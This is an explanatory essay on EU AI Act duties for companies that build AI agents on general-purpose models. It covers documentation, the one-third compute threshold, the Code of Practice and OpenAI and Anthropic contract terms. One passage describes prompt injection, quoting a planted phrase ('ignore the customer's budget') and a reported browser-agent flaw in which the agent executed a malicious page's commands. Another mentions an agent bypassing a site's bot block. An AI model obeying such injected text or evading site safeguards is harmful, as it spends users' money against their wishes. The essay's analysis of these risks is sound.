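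The practical reasons are good, but foreseeability is a less convincing reason to draw the line here, because a developer may also fail to foresee what a very small modification does. If the original provider cannot foresee modifications above the line, it should presumably consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment, because otherwise no model provider would have to consider them.

In April 2026, the European Commission repeated in its FAQ that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, that more may meet it as companies use more compute to modify models, and that its approach may change.

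### What a builder owes after crossing the line

Recital 109 limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification itself. An agent builder can therefore add to the existing technical documentation, describing what it changed and which new data it used, instead of writing its own from scratch. The guidelines apply the same limit to the other duties in Article 53, so the copyright policy and the public summary of training content need to cover only the data used for the modification. A builder based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative within it.

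If the original model is a systemic-risk model, the guidelines presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the builder must comply with Article 55 as well. The builder must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will meet it, and must state the compute to two significant figures and how it estimated that figure. A builder that plans such a training run will often have to notify the Commission before the training is finished.

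On its help pages, the European Commission describes the duties after a significant modification as documenting the changes and the new data, which is accurate only for models without systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission uses recital 109 to limit the documentation and copyright duties but mentions no similar limit on the duties in Article 55. Such a limit would be hard to apply because, while a builder can describe its own training data separately from the laboratory's, it cannot test the dangers of its fine-tuning separately from the model it fine-tuned.

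These duties add to those the builder already has for its agent as an AI system. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats modifying a high-risk system and significantly changing a model as separate triggers that can shift duties, so a builder has to check for both.

### Models whose developers exclude the EU

A builder can also become a model provider without changing any of the model's parameters. Suppose a developer first supplies its model to a builder outside the EU market, and the builder then puts the model into a system and sells that system in the EU. Under the guidelines, the model itself counts as placed on the EU market at that moment, and the developer is normally its provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

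The exception is when the model's developer has excluded its distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its integration into systems meant for the EU. A builder that integrates the model into such a system anyway becomes the model's provider. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, so someone must be responsible for that compliance.

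The guidelines do not explain what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. A licence that denies rights only to companies based in the EU, while letting others sell products there, would probably not qualify, because the model could still reach the EU market. It is harder to say whether a licence clause is enough when anyone in Europe can still download the weights.

For the builder, this is worse than crossing the one-third line. Recital 109 limits the duties of companies that modify a model, but this builder has not modified one, so the full set of duties seems to apply. It would have to document a training process it did not run and summarise training data it has probably never seen. The exemption from documentation duties for open-source models would not help, because the Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use the model, and this one excludes the EU. A builder that takes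 the rule seriously will choose a different model.

### An agent on downloaded weights

Suppose the travel firm stops using the laboratory's model and downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 2.7×10^24 operations for the original training, so the threshold is a third of that, or 9×10^23. The firm repeats its fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations, about 0.4% of the original compute. This time the firm is clearly the modifier, because it holds the weights and does the training itself, but it remains far below the threshold. Its loop, memory and payment tool again add no training compute.

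The developer that uploaded the weights therefore remains the model provider, and the firm is only an agent builder. But if the licence clearly excludes the EU, the firm becomes the model provider as soon as it offers the agent there, even if it does no fine-tuning. The firm should therefore read the licence before doing any calculations. CMS also advises builders to record why their modifications do not make them model providers. In this case, the record would take a page at most.

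Several companies often modify the same open-weight model in turn, and the guidelines do not address this. One company might fine-tune the model with 20% of its original training compute and publish the result, and the travel firm might then add another 20%. Together they exceed the one-third threshold, but neither exceeds it alone. If each modification counts separately, the original developer remains the only model provider, even though it made neither modification and may not know about them.

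## What must a model provider tell an agent builder?

Most agent builders never become model providers, so they depend on the company that trained the model for much of what they know about it. Article 53(1) gives that company two documentation duties, one towards authorities and one towards builders. The Digital Omnibus kept both, as the current text on the European Commission's help pages shows. Under point (a), the provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give this file to authorities on request. The duty to builders under point (b) extends to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into their systems, so a firm can ask for information while it is still choosing a model.

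The information a provider gives builders must contain at least the elements in Annex XII. It must also give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. A provider that covers every element of the annex but leaves out a serious weakness of the model has not complied.

How much the second standard helps a builder depends partly on the builder's own duties. The travel firm needs hardly any information about the model to meet its duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, a firm with a recruitment agent will have to declare the agent's accuracy in its instructions for use under Article 15, so it has much better grounds for asking how accurate the model is. Recital 101 gives a broader purpose, since it mentions builders' obligations "under this or other regulations", but Article 53 mentions only obligations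 under the Act, and a recital cannot extend an article by itself. The travel firm's claim to information therefore rests mainly on the words "good understanding".

### Annex XII, read for an agent

The European Commission's *Annex XII* contains eleven elements, none of which mentions agents. Eight are in a general description of the model, and three cover its components and development.

The provider must state the model's release date, methods of distribution, licence, architecture and number of parameters. Of these, the method of distribution matters most to an agent builder, because a model behind an API can change without any action by the builder, while downloaded weights stay the same. The provider must also supply its acceptable use policy, which may restrict what agents can do.

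The model's intended tasks, and the type and nature of the systems it can go into, show whether the provider considers agents a proper use of the model. If the laboratory lists only chatbots and translation tools, the travel firm knows that it is adding a payment tool without the laboratory's backing.

The annex lists the format of inputs and outputs twice, the second time with their maximum size. Format matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because software has to read the output. The travel firm's code must recognise that the model has requested a payment and extract the right date and amount. The maximum size limits how long the agent can work before the software has to shorten its history. Suppose the model accepts 200,000 tokens and each web page adds 8,000. The firm's software sends the whole history in every round, so twenty-five pages reach the limit, and a booking may take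 thirty rounds. If the software then cuts the customer's first message, the model no longer receives the request for a trip in May.

Element 1(d) is the most relevant to agents. It covers how the model interacts, "or can be used to interact", with hardware or software outside it, which includes the browser, the payment tool and the memory. The words "can be used" extend the element to tools that the builder connects, so the laboratory cannot describe only the tools it supplies. At a minimum, it should explain how the model requests a tool, whether the model can request several at once and what the tool should return. The element applies only "where applicable", but a laboratory that advertises tool use can hardly argue that it does not apply. Element 1(d) less clearly covers how reliably the model uses tools, because "how" most naturally refers to the mechanism.

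Element 1(e) covers the versions of relevant software, such as the code library a builder uses to call the API. Element 2(a) covers the technical means needed to integrate the model, such as instructions for use, infrastructure and tools. "Tools" here means what an engineer needs to build the model into a product, so this element would cover the code library but not the travel agent's browser.

The last element is information on the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, where it came from and how the provider curated it. An agent builder would want to know whether the model was trained on real booking sites or only on simulated ones, but the provider can meet this requirement without giving that much detail.

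### What the Model Documentation Form adds and leaves out

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* includes a form that signatories can complete to meet Annex XII. The form collects the information for builders and authorities in one place, with crosses beside each entry to show who should receive it. Providers should give builders the entries marked for them without being asked, but authorities must request theirs, state a purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary.

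The table shows how the *Model Documentation Form* divides the main subjects.

| Subject | Agent builders | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of integration, required hardware and software | Yes | No | No |
| Number of parameters | Range | Two significant figures | Range |
| Licence | Type of licence | Link to the licence | Link to the licence |
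| Training data | Types, sources and curation | Also selection, amount, and checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Same as the AI Office, with a rougher amount |
| Training process and design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | No | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy used in training | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries are meant to be short, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the architecture, 200 for intended uses, up to 300 for the types of system, 300 for data curation, and 100 each for the means of integration, the required hardware and the required software. A builder can expect about 1,100 words of description in total, plus some ticked boxes, dates and links. The descriptions that only authorities receive come to about 1,900 words.

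The entry on types of system lists examples beginning with "autonomous systems", the Form's closest reference to agents. The provider may describe either the systems its model can go into or those it should not go into. Annex XII requires the first. A provider that writes only "not for use in weapons" has completed the entry. The travel firm can infer from this that a booking agent is allowed, but not whether the model would do the work well.

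The Form has no separate entry for element 1(d). The nearest entries cover hardware and software "required to use the model", which a payment tool is not. A careful laboratory would describe tool use under the means of integration, but the Form does not require this. Since following the Code does not prove compliance, a signatory that fills in the Form but leaves out tool use may still fall short of Annex XII. Oliver and Bommasani's recital (c) also supports telling builders more, since under it signatories may need to take market and technological developments into account when they inform builders.

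The Form also has no entry for limitations, although Article 53 uses that very word, and none for test results.

The missing compute figure makes it hard for builders that plan to retrain a model to check the one-third threshold. They cannot estimate the figure from the Form either, because it gives them no information on the number of training tokens and only a range for the number of parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters, the range is 100 to 500 billion.

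### What the AI Office can learn about agents

Providers of systemic-risk models have to document more. Section 2 of *Annex XI* (2024) also requires them to describe in detail their evaluation strategies and results, including how they identified the model's limitations. They must also describe the measures they took for adversarial testing and, where applicable, the system architecture, explaining how software components "build or feed into each other". For an agent, the architecture description would show how the model, the loop, the memory and the tools fit together.

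Signatories meet these requirements through Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. The documentation it calls for includes a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows. The AI Office can obtain this description and could use it to find out which kinds of agents run on the model.

Builders have no general right to this file. The travel firm could probably learn more about its product's likely weaknesses from the laboratory's evaluation results than from the Form, but those results are among the information meant for authorities. A national authority checking a recruitment agent can also ask, through the AI Office, for details of the underlying model that the agent's builder has never seen. Commitment 10 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) helps builders somewhat by having signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports "as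 necessary". Those summaries concern systemic risks, so they are more likely to cover cyberattacks than wrong travel dates.

One reason for the division is that detailed test results can help competitors and attackers. Another is that a popular model may have many thousands of builders. But confidentiality is a weaker reason than it seems because, according to Oliver and Bommasani's introductory note, everyone who receives information from the Form, including builders, must keep it confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures.

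### A completed form for the travel agent

If the laboratory filled in the Form honestly and with agents in mind, the entries that bear on tools might read like this:

- Intended uses: writing and summarising text, programming, customer support, scheduling, and tasks of several steps that use tools.
- Types of AI systems: conversational assistants, decision support, and autonomous systems that a person can interrupt. Not for the control of critical infrastructure.
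- Technical means for integration: an API. The builder sends a description of each tool along with the conversation. The model replies with text or with a structured request naming a tool and its inputs. The builder's software carries out the request and returns the result.
- Required hardware: N/A, since the model runs on the laboratory's servers.
- Required software: N/A. A code library is available but optional.
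- Maximum input size: 200,000 tokens of text.

These answers are invented, but they follow the Form's instructions, which use a model offered through an API as the example of when to write "N/A" under hardware. The answers tell the firm that it may build a booking agent and how to connect the payment tool, but not how often the model picks the wrong month or what the model does if a hotel's web page contains the words "ignore the customer's budget".

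If the firm switches to the browser that runs on the laboratory's servers, it will also need to know which sites the browser blocks and what data it stores. The Form has no entry for hosted tools, though element 1(d) covers how the model interacts with them.

### Asking for more

Under Measure 1.2, a builder can request information beyond what is in the Form. Signatories must publish contact details for these requests, normally on their website. They must provide the additional information the builder needs to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations "relevant for its integration" into the builder's system, and to comply with the Act. They must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days except in exceptional circumstances.

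Measure 1.2 is better read as covering information that a builder needs for either purpose, even though it joins the two with "and". A laboratory might argue that the builder must need the information for both, in which case the travel firm could demand almost nothing, because it has few duties under the Act. That argument is weak because Article 53 joins the same two purposes with "and", and there the provider's information plainly has to achieve each of them. A signatory that read Measure 1.2 more narrowly would be using the Code to take away something the Act gives.

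Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Both the article and the measure apply without prejudice to intellectual property and confidential business information, and neither explains how to weigh these against a builder's need to know. The laboratory initially decides what is confidential, and the travel firm cannot check that decision without seeing the information. The confidentiality rules for recipients help the firm, since the laboratory can share a figure with one builder without publishing it.

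The 14-day limit binds only companies that have signed the transparency chapter. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so a builder that uses its models has to rely on Article 53 itself, which sets no deadline for answering questions.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty to give builders a "good understanding" will achieve much, because its content is underspecified. In their example, a provider discloses that its model performs well across a broad range of tasks and adds only high-level caveats about its limitations. They write that the Act gives builders limited procedural means to demand more specific information. The 14-day rule partly addresses this, but it governs how quickly a signatory must reply and leaves the signatory considerable room to decide how much detail is "necessary". If the laboratory refuses, the travel firm has to take the matter to the AI Office, which is a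 lot of trouble for a small company that could switch to another model.

### Four things the Form does not cover

The travel firm would first want to know how often the model makes mistakes when it calls a tool. A small error rate adds up over a long task. If 1% of calls contain a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in thirty calls is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 3%. The firm might reasonably insist on human approval of payments at the 1% rate but skip it at 0.1%.

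An error rate is a limitation in the ordinary sense, and it is clearly relevant to integration, so the firm has a good claim to any error rates the laboratory already has. But Measure 1.2 requires signatories to provide information and does not mention new tests, so the laboratory need not test the firm's payment tool. For the firm's own tools, the laboratory could also fairly reply that errors depend on how the firm describes a tool to the model, and that the firm can measure the errors itself with a few hundred trial bookings.

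The firm will find it harder to measure the model's resistance to instructions hidden in web pages. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the customer's wishes and the text of a web page through the same channel and may obey either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers found several such weaknesses in Perplexity's browser agent Comet in 2025, including one where the agent could execute a malicious page's content as commands. A travel agent that reads dozens of unfamiliar pages with access to a customer's card is an obvious target. Good attacks take skill to write, so a small firm's own tests may show little. The laboratory might reasonably refuse to share the attacks that worked, but it could still disclose what percentage of a standard set succeeded. The firm's claim to that figure is probably the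 strongest of the four.

The firm would also want to know how the model behaves over long tasks. The maximum input size shows how much text the model accepts, but the model may stop following an early instruction long before it reaches that limit. A provider of a systemic-risk model has probably tested long tasks already, and the Code does not stop it from sharing the results with builders. In principle, "capabilities and limitations" covers performance on long tasks, but the laboratory could reply within a day that "performance may decline on longer tasks", which is true but would not help a builder choose between ten rounds and thirty.

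Finally, the firm would want notice before the model changes. Article 53 requires the provider to keep its information up to date, and under Measure 1.1 signatories update the documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. Neither text requires them to alert builders. The Form has a date and a version number, so a builder can check it regularly for updates. However, further training could make the model request payments more readily without changing its architecture, size, formats or intended uses. The provider might then have nothing to update except the list of versions. The firm could ask whether the model's behaviour had changed, but by then customers might have noticed. If the firm has enough bargaining power, it can get a contract clause that requires notice.

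Builders of high-risk agents have a stronger case on the first three points because they can argue that they need the answers to comply with the Act. They may also have separate claims to cooperation. The Commission could help other builders without new legislation, because Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII to reflect technological developments. It could expand the minimum list to include tool-call reliability or notice of changes.

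### Open models

Article 53(2) exempts open models from both sets of documentation, unless they are systemic-risk models. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage.

Suppose the travel firm moves to the open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. If the exemption applies, the firm can no longer demand Annex XII information or an answer within 14 days, and must rely on what the developer has published. In exchange, it can run as many tests as it likes on its own machines, and it no longer needs notice of changes, because the model will not change unless the firm changes it. It still has no access to the developer's own test results and may not have the staff to run equivalent tests.

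Many developers may believe they are exempt when they are not. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the public repositories that existed by 2 September 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. They suspect that some publishers rely on the exemption simply because their model is on the platform, and point out that the licence and the published information must also meet the conditions. Their evidence is indirect and comes mainly from earlier studies that found many missing licences and model descriptions. A restrictive licence can help the travel firm, because a provider outside the exemption owes it the full documentation.

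### What companies disclose in practice

The Act does not require providers to publish what they tell builders, so outsiders cannot easily check whether providers comply. The available studies cover public documents and will miss anything a provider sends its customers privately.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe a model, dataset or application. Only 1,394 of them (0.033%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Two researchers sorted these by hand and found that 1,129 were statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two long. Some owners affirmed that they complied, and others passed responsibility to users, usually without explaining how anyone would comply. The low percentage is weak evidence of poor documentation, because most repositories do not contain a general-purpose model and a developer can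 document a model well without naming the Act. The vague statements are stronger evidence, because a builder who reads one learns who the owner thinks is responsible but not what the model can do.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the content of the documentation for 39 models from 13 providers, using 21 questions based on the Act's documentation requirements. The average score was 26.9 out of 42 (64%), and scores ranged from 18 to 38. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, scored highest. Developers can evidently document a model much more fully than most do. But a high score does not guarantee that a builder will find out how the model handles tools.

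The largest developers have become less open by another measure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using the companies' own reports and, for six of them, information the researchers gathered. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from the index adding new indicators and several new companies, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

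Three of the new index's indicators would interest any agent builder. They cover whether a company discloses which agent protocols its model supports, how it numbers and retires versions, and what has changed between versions. None of the three has its own entry in the Model Documentation Form. Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. The Code was only months old, so the difference may mean that companies that were already more open were more willing to sign.

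The fullest evidence on agents comes from Staufer and colleagues. They selected 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates, with a cut-off at the end of 2025. An agent had to carry out tasks with little oversight, act through tools, handle general-purpose work and be available to the public. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. About 23% of the companies replied, but only four made substantive comments.

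The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields overall, but for 135 of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation, eight per agent. The share of safety and evaluation fields left empty was 66% for agents that automate business processes, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. For 25 of the 30 agents, the company disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information on third-party testing. Companies were more willing to publish capability benchmarks, which were available for nine agents.

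The index covers what companies disclose about their agents but not what they disclose about the underlying models, so it does not measure compliance with Article 53(1)(b). It does show which companies are able to report on an agent as a whole. Only four agents had a system card, a report on testing and safety, that covered the agent and not just its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the index's case studies counts only two. All four were built by companies that had also trained the model. Most of the other companies outside China relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from several providers. A builder that offers such a choice needs good information from each provider and has to test its scaffolding with each model.

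## What can API terms and usage policies settle?

A builder that pays for access to a model also accepts the provider's contract, which normally includes a usage policy on what customers may do with the model. These documents settle some matters that the Act leaves open, such as which company bears the loss when an agent makes an expensive mistake, but they cannot settle either company's obligations to regulators.

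The Act hardly regulates API terms and usage policies. Annex XII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, requires providers to give builders the applicable use policies and the licence, but it sets no minimum content for either. A provider could meet this part of the annex with one sentence allowing every lawful use.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code's safety chapter, tighter usage rules are one of the remedies for an unacceptable systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues link this remedy to two further steps with "and", so the signatory must also add safeguards and assess the model again. Measure 3.5's examples of monitoring include collecting information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow, which would be useful only if some customers break the rules.

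### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's new *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's new *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The contracts behind the policies are older. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* to 17 June 2025. The table draws on these documents, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. An indemnity is a promise to cover what another company has to pay when a third party makes a claim against it.

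| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for agents | The customer is solely responsible for all use of the model's outputs | Whoever builds or deploys an agent must ensure that its actions follow the usage policy |
| Human approval | Review of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Review by a qualified person in 11 areas; a person able to stop dangerous equipment |
| Grounds for suspension | Breach, legal requirement or security emergency | Suspected breach, attack, legal obstacle, much higher costs or loss of a supplier |
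| Indemnity from the provider | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Indemnity from the builder | Any claim related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims related to inputs, or to breaches of the usage policy and certain other terms |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' payments, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |
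| Changes to the service | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | No specific clause in the commercial terms |

Anthropic's usage policy makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including any actions "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". This doesn't cover everything an agent does, because an agent can make a serious mistake without breaking the policy. OpenAI has a more detailed rule on agents, but wrote it for its own products, which it calls "dots and related agentic features". The general clauses matter more for a builder that uses the API.

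Some of the prohibitions affect agents more than chatbots. Anthropic forbids customers from bypassing the guardrails or terms of other platforms. If a booking site blocks automated visitors and a firm's AI travel agent gets past the block, the firm may have broken its contract with Anthropic as well as the site's rules. A chatbot that only recommends the site is very unlikely to cause such a breach.

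Both companies also restrict how builders may use an agent's records. Suppose a firm's agent runs on either company's model, and the firm wants to use the agent's successful bookings to train an open-weight model that is cheaper to run. OpenAI bans this if the new model is meant to replace its own, and the ban also covers selecting "trajectories" (step-by-step records of what an agent did). Anthropic requires prior authorisation for training any AI model on its models' outputs. A builder can therefore stay far below the Commission's one-third threshold for becoming a model provider and still breach its contract.

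### Where a person has to approve

Anthropic's rules on human approval are more precise. In the 11 areas, a person with suitable training or experience, and the authority to change the model's recommendation, must meaningfully review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. The areas overlap with Annex III of the Act in covering employment, credit, insurance and university admissions, but they also include tax advice and rental applications.

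Where the law permits, some favourable decisions need no prior human review. For example, an insurer's AI agent may pay a claim in full, but a person has to review a refusal or a reduced payment. This rule makes sense if the purpose is to protect the individual, though an insurer worried about fraud might want people to review the full payments instead.

For machines that could injure someone, Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, must also enforce limits such as maximum speed and force. A model provider can require this without knowing anything about the particular machine. The same approach would suit a payment tool, which could refuse any purchase above the customer's budget whatever the model requested, but the policy does not extend it to payments.

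OpenAI's rule is broader and vaguer. It bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and lists "transactions" among its examples. The rule covers actions that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests", in areas "such as" finance, housing and employment. Booking a weekend flight probably falls outside this rule, but spending €15,000 of a family's savings on a cruise is less clearly exempt.

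A firm that sells a recruitment agent has another year before the Act's high-risk rules apply, but if its agent runs on either company's model, it needs human review now. Contractual rules can also change quickly. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. A firm that sold CV-ranking software to employers could reasonably have concluded that it needed no reviewer. The current policy applies to anyone who uses the model for such a recommendation, so the firm now needs a reviewer.

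### What a contract cannot change

A contract binds the companies that agreed to it, but it cannot cancel their duties under the Act. If the laboratory's terms made the travel firm responsible for every risk from the agent, the laboratory would still have to assess the systemic risks of its model, and the Commission could still fine it for failing to do so. Section D.1 of Anthropic's commercial terms instead requires each party to comply with the laws that apply to its own side of the service.

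A usage policy also does little to reduce what a provider has to assess. If the laboratory bans cyberattacks, it must still include them in its risk assessment, because it can easily foresee that someone will ignore the ban. Measure 5.1 of the safety chapter requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and a written ban does not stop an attacker until the provider notices the breach and closes the account. For this kind of risk, the policy is useful mainly as grounds for technical measures such as monitoring, filters and suspension. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it.

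A developer can use its terms to pass its duties to a builder only if it clearly excludes its model from the EU market and the builder brings the model there anyway. A developer that wants European customers therefore cannot use its terms this way.

### Disclaimers and the high-risk class

Terms can also affect whether an AI system is classified as high-risk, because that depends largely on the system's intended purpose. A company that sells a general-purpose agent might therefore prohibit recruitment and credit scoring in its terms and conclude that the agent is not high-risk.

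The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which are separate from its guidelines on general-purpose models, address whether a provider can exclude high-risk uses through its terms of service. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, excluding a use in the terms is not enough if the provider's overall positioning or examples promote that use. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them.

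WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) warns that providers cannot escape the high-risk class through broad disclaimers or generic contractual exclusions. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* is more cautious, concluding that a simple exclusion "may not prevent" a general-purpose system from being classed as high-risk. Both can be right if the outcome depends on the provider's other materials. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that regulators may infer the intended use from a broad range of materials, including promotional ones. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) advises providers to define intended uses consistently across technical documentation, instructions and contract terms. An exclusion that appears in all of these, and that the sales team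 respects, should still carry some weight with regulators.

This is easy for the travel firm, which advertises a booking agent. Nobody would infer from its website that the agent ranks job applicants. But if a firm sells an "assistant for any office task" and shows it sorting CVs in a video, banning recruitment uses in its terms would not help.

The draft concerns AI systems, so a laboratory that supplies only a model through an API does not have to classify it this way, but one that sells a finished agent does. Anthropic's usage policy covers both its apps and its API, and it permits screening job candidates if a qualified person reviews the result. Because the policy sets conditions on this use rather than excluding it, a regulator following the draft's reasoning could treat it as evidence that recruitment is among the intended purposes of the laboratory's general-purpose agent, although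 no one seems to have tested this argument. Human review would not necessarily take the agent out of the high-risk class. Skadden mentions an exception for systems that do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, but a ranking usually influences the person who reads it.

These guidelines do not appear to be final. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are still labelled "draft" on the Commission's page. Stakeholders could comment until 23 June, and there is no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Even a final version would not bind the courts, but companies now know that the Commission is unlikely to accept a bare disclaimer.

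### Who should bear the risk?

There is a good case for giving the builder most of the responsibility for an agent's actions. The travel firm chose the payment tool and decided that purchases needed no approval. It can add a confirmation screen in an afternoon, whereas the laboratory may not know the tool exists. But the laboratory can see patterns across many customers and quickly cut off any that are dangerous. Contract terms also apply to the many agents outside the high-risk class, for which the Act requires little of the builder.

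The terms on money are harder to defend in this way. Suppose the firm pays Anthropic €2,000 a month, which caps liability at €24,000. The model starts to confuse dates, and the firm has to refund 300 tickets at an average of €180, or €54,000. Even if the firm could prove that Anthropic was at fault, it would recover less than half. It would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic supplies its outputs "as is" and does not warrant their accuracy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is slightly better for the firm, since it warrants that the services will materially match their documentation. If the documentation specified a format for tool requests and the model did not follow it, the firm would have a claim, up to the cap.

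OpenAI's indemnity is worse for the builder, who must cover what OpenAI has to pay on any third-party claim related to the builder's application. The clause makes no exception for mistakes by the model, and the cap does not apply. Builders get narrow protection in return. Both providers cover intellectual property claims, but not those that arise from combining the service with other companies' technology, and an agent is such a combination. A travel agent is also unlikely to face many copyright claims.

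Liability caps seem to be normal in the industry. State of AI, an online wiki, reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and 33% offer an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and it attributes these March 2025 figures to TermScout and Stanford CodeX. This evidence is second-hand, and the same page gives a cap for Anthropic that differs from the current terms. But if the figures are roughly right, a small firm cannot easily avoid such caps by changing supplier.

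A small firm also has little influence over the wording. Large customers may be able to negotiate, but a three-person travel firm will accept the standard terms. With 30 days' notice, Anthropic can change its commercial terms or end the contract without giving a reason. Section M.6 provides that neither party counts as the drafter, which removes the common rule that courts read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it.

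Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties do not adequately solve the problem of fragmented responsibility. The API terms illustrate the problem. The builder must judge whether the model's outputs suit its product, yet the provider need not give it an error rate for tool calls unless the builder can show that Article 53 entitles it to one. It seems fair to make the builder responsible for approval steps and permissions, which it controls, but much less fair to make it bear the whole cost of a model fault that only the provider could have found.

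The clauses on changes have a similar weakness. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces functionality, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that made the model more likely to request payments would arguably not reduce functionality, so OpenAI would not have to give notice. Anthropic's commercial terms do not mention model retirement. A builder that depends on one model version should ask for a separate clause covering that version.

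### Do providers enforce their policies against agent builders?

Providers do close accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. The figure covers users in general and does not show how many of them had built agents or how many had left out a required human review.

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped people from using their consumer subscription logins to run agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program, and urged them to use API keys instead, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. This was the clearest action that affected third-party agents, and it had nothing to do with safety. The rule determines how an agent reaches the model, regardless of what the agent then does. It shows that a provider can change the conditions for a whole group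 of agents at once, but not that providers check how builders supervise their agents.

Checking that would be difficult. Once the model has requested a payment, the travel firm's software either asks the customer to confirm or pays immediately, and the laboratory may be unable to tell which. Under section D.2, Anthropic can ask a customer for information about its use of the service, but it needs some reason to ask. OpenAI used to know more in advance because, according to the changelog of its usage policies, it required developers to register their applications. In November 2022 it replaced that requirement with automated and manual monitoring for violations. Registration may have become impractical with so many developers, but monitoring is better at finding forbidden content than at finding a missing approval step.

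### The wrong flights under Anthropic's terms

Suppose the laboratory in the travel case is Anthropic, the firm is in Lisbon and uses the standard commercial terms, and the agent has just spent €180 on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month. The firm's contract is with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, and a dispute the parties cannot settle goes to an arbitrator in Dublin.

The firm has not broken the usage policy. Travel is not one of the 11 areas, so no qualified person had to review the purchase. The firm had to tell the customer that they were dealing with an AI, which Article 50 of the Act also requires. The mistake alone gives Anthropic no reason to suspend the firm's access.

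Section D.3 of the commercial terms matters more because it makes the firm responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before it uses them. The firm chose to let payments through without review. D.3 also requires the firm to warn users to check factual statements independently. That is reasonable advice for a chatbot that suggests flights, but this customer learned the date only after the agent had paid, so they could not check it beforehand.

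If the firm refunds the €180, it will almost certainly bear the loss itself. Anthropic does not guarantee accuracy, and its indemnity would not apply because the customer's complaint is not about intellectual property. The customer's rights against the firm come from contract and consumer law, and an agreement between the firm and Anthropic cannot reduce them.

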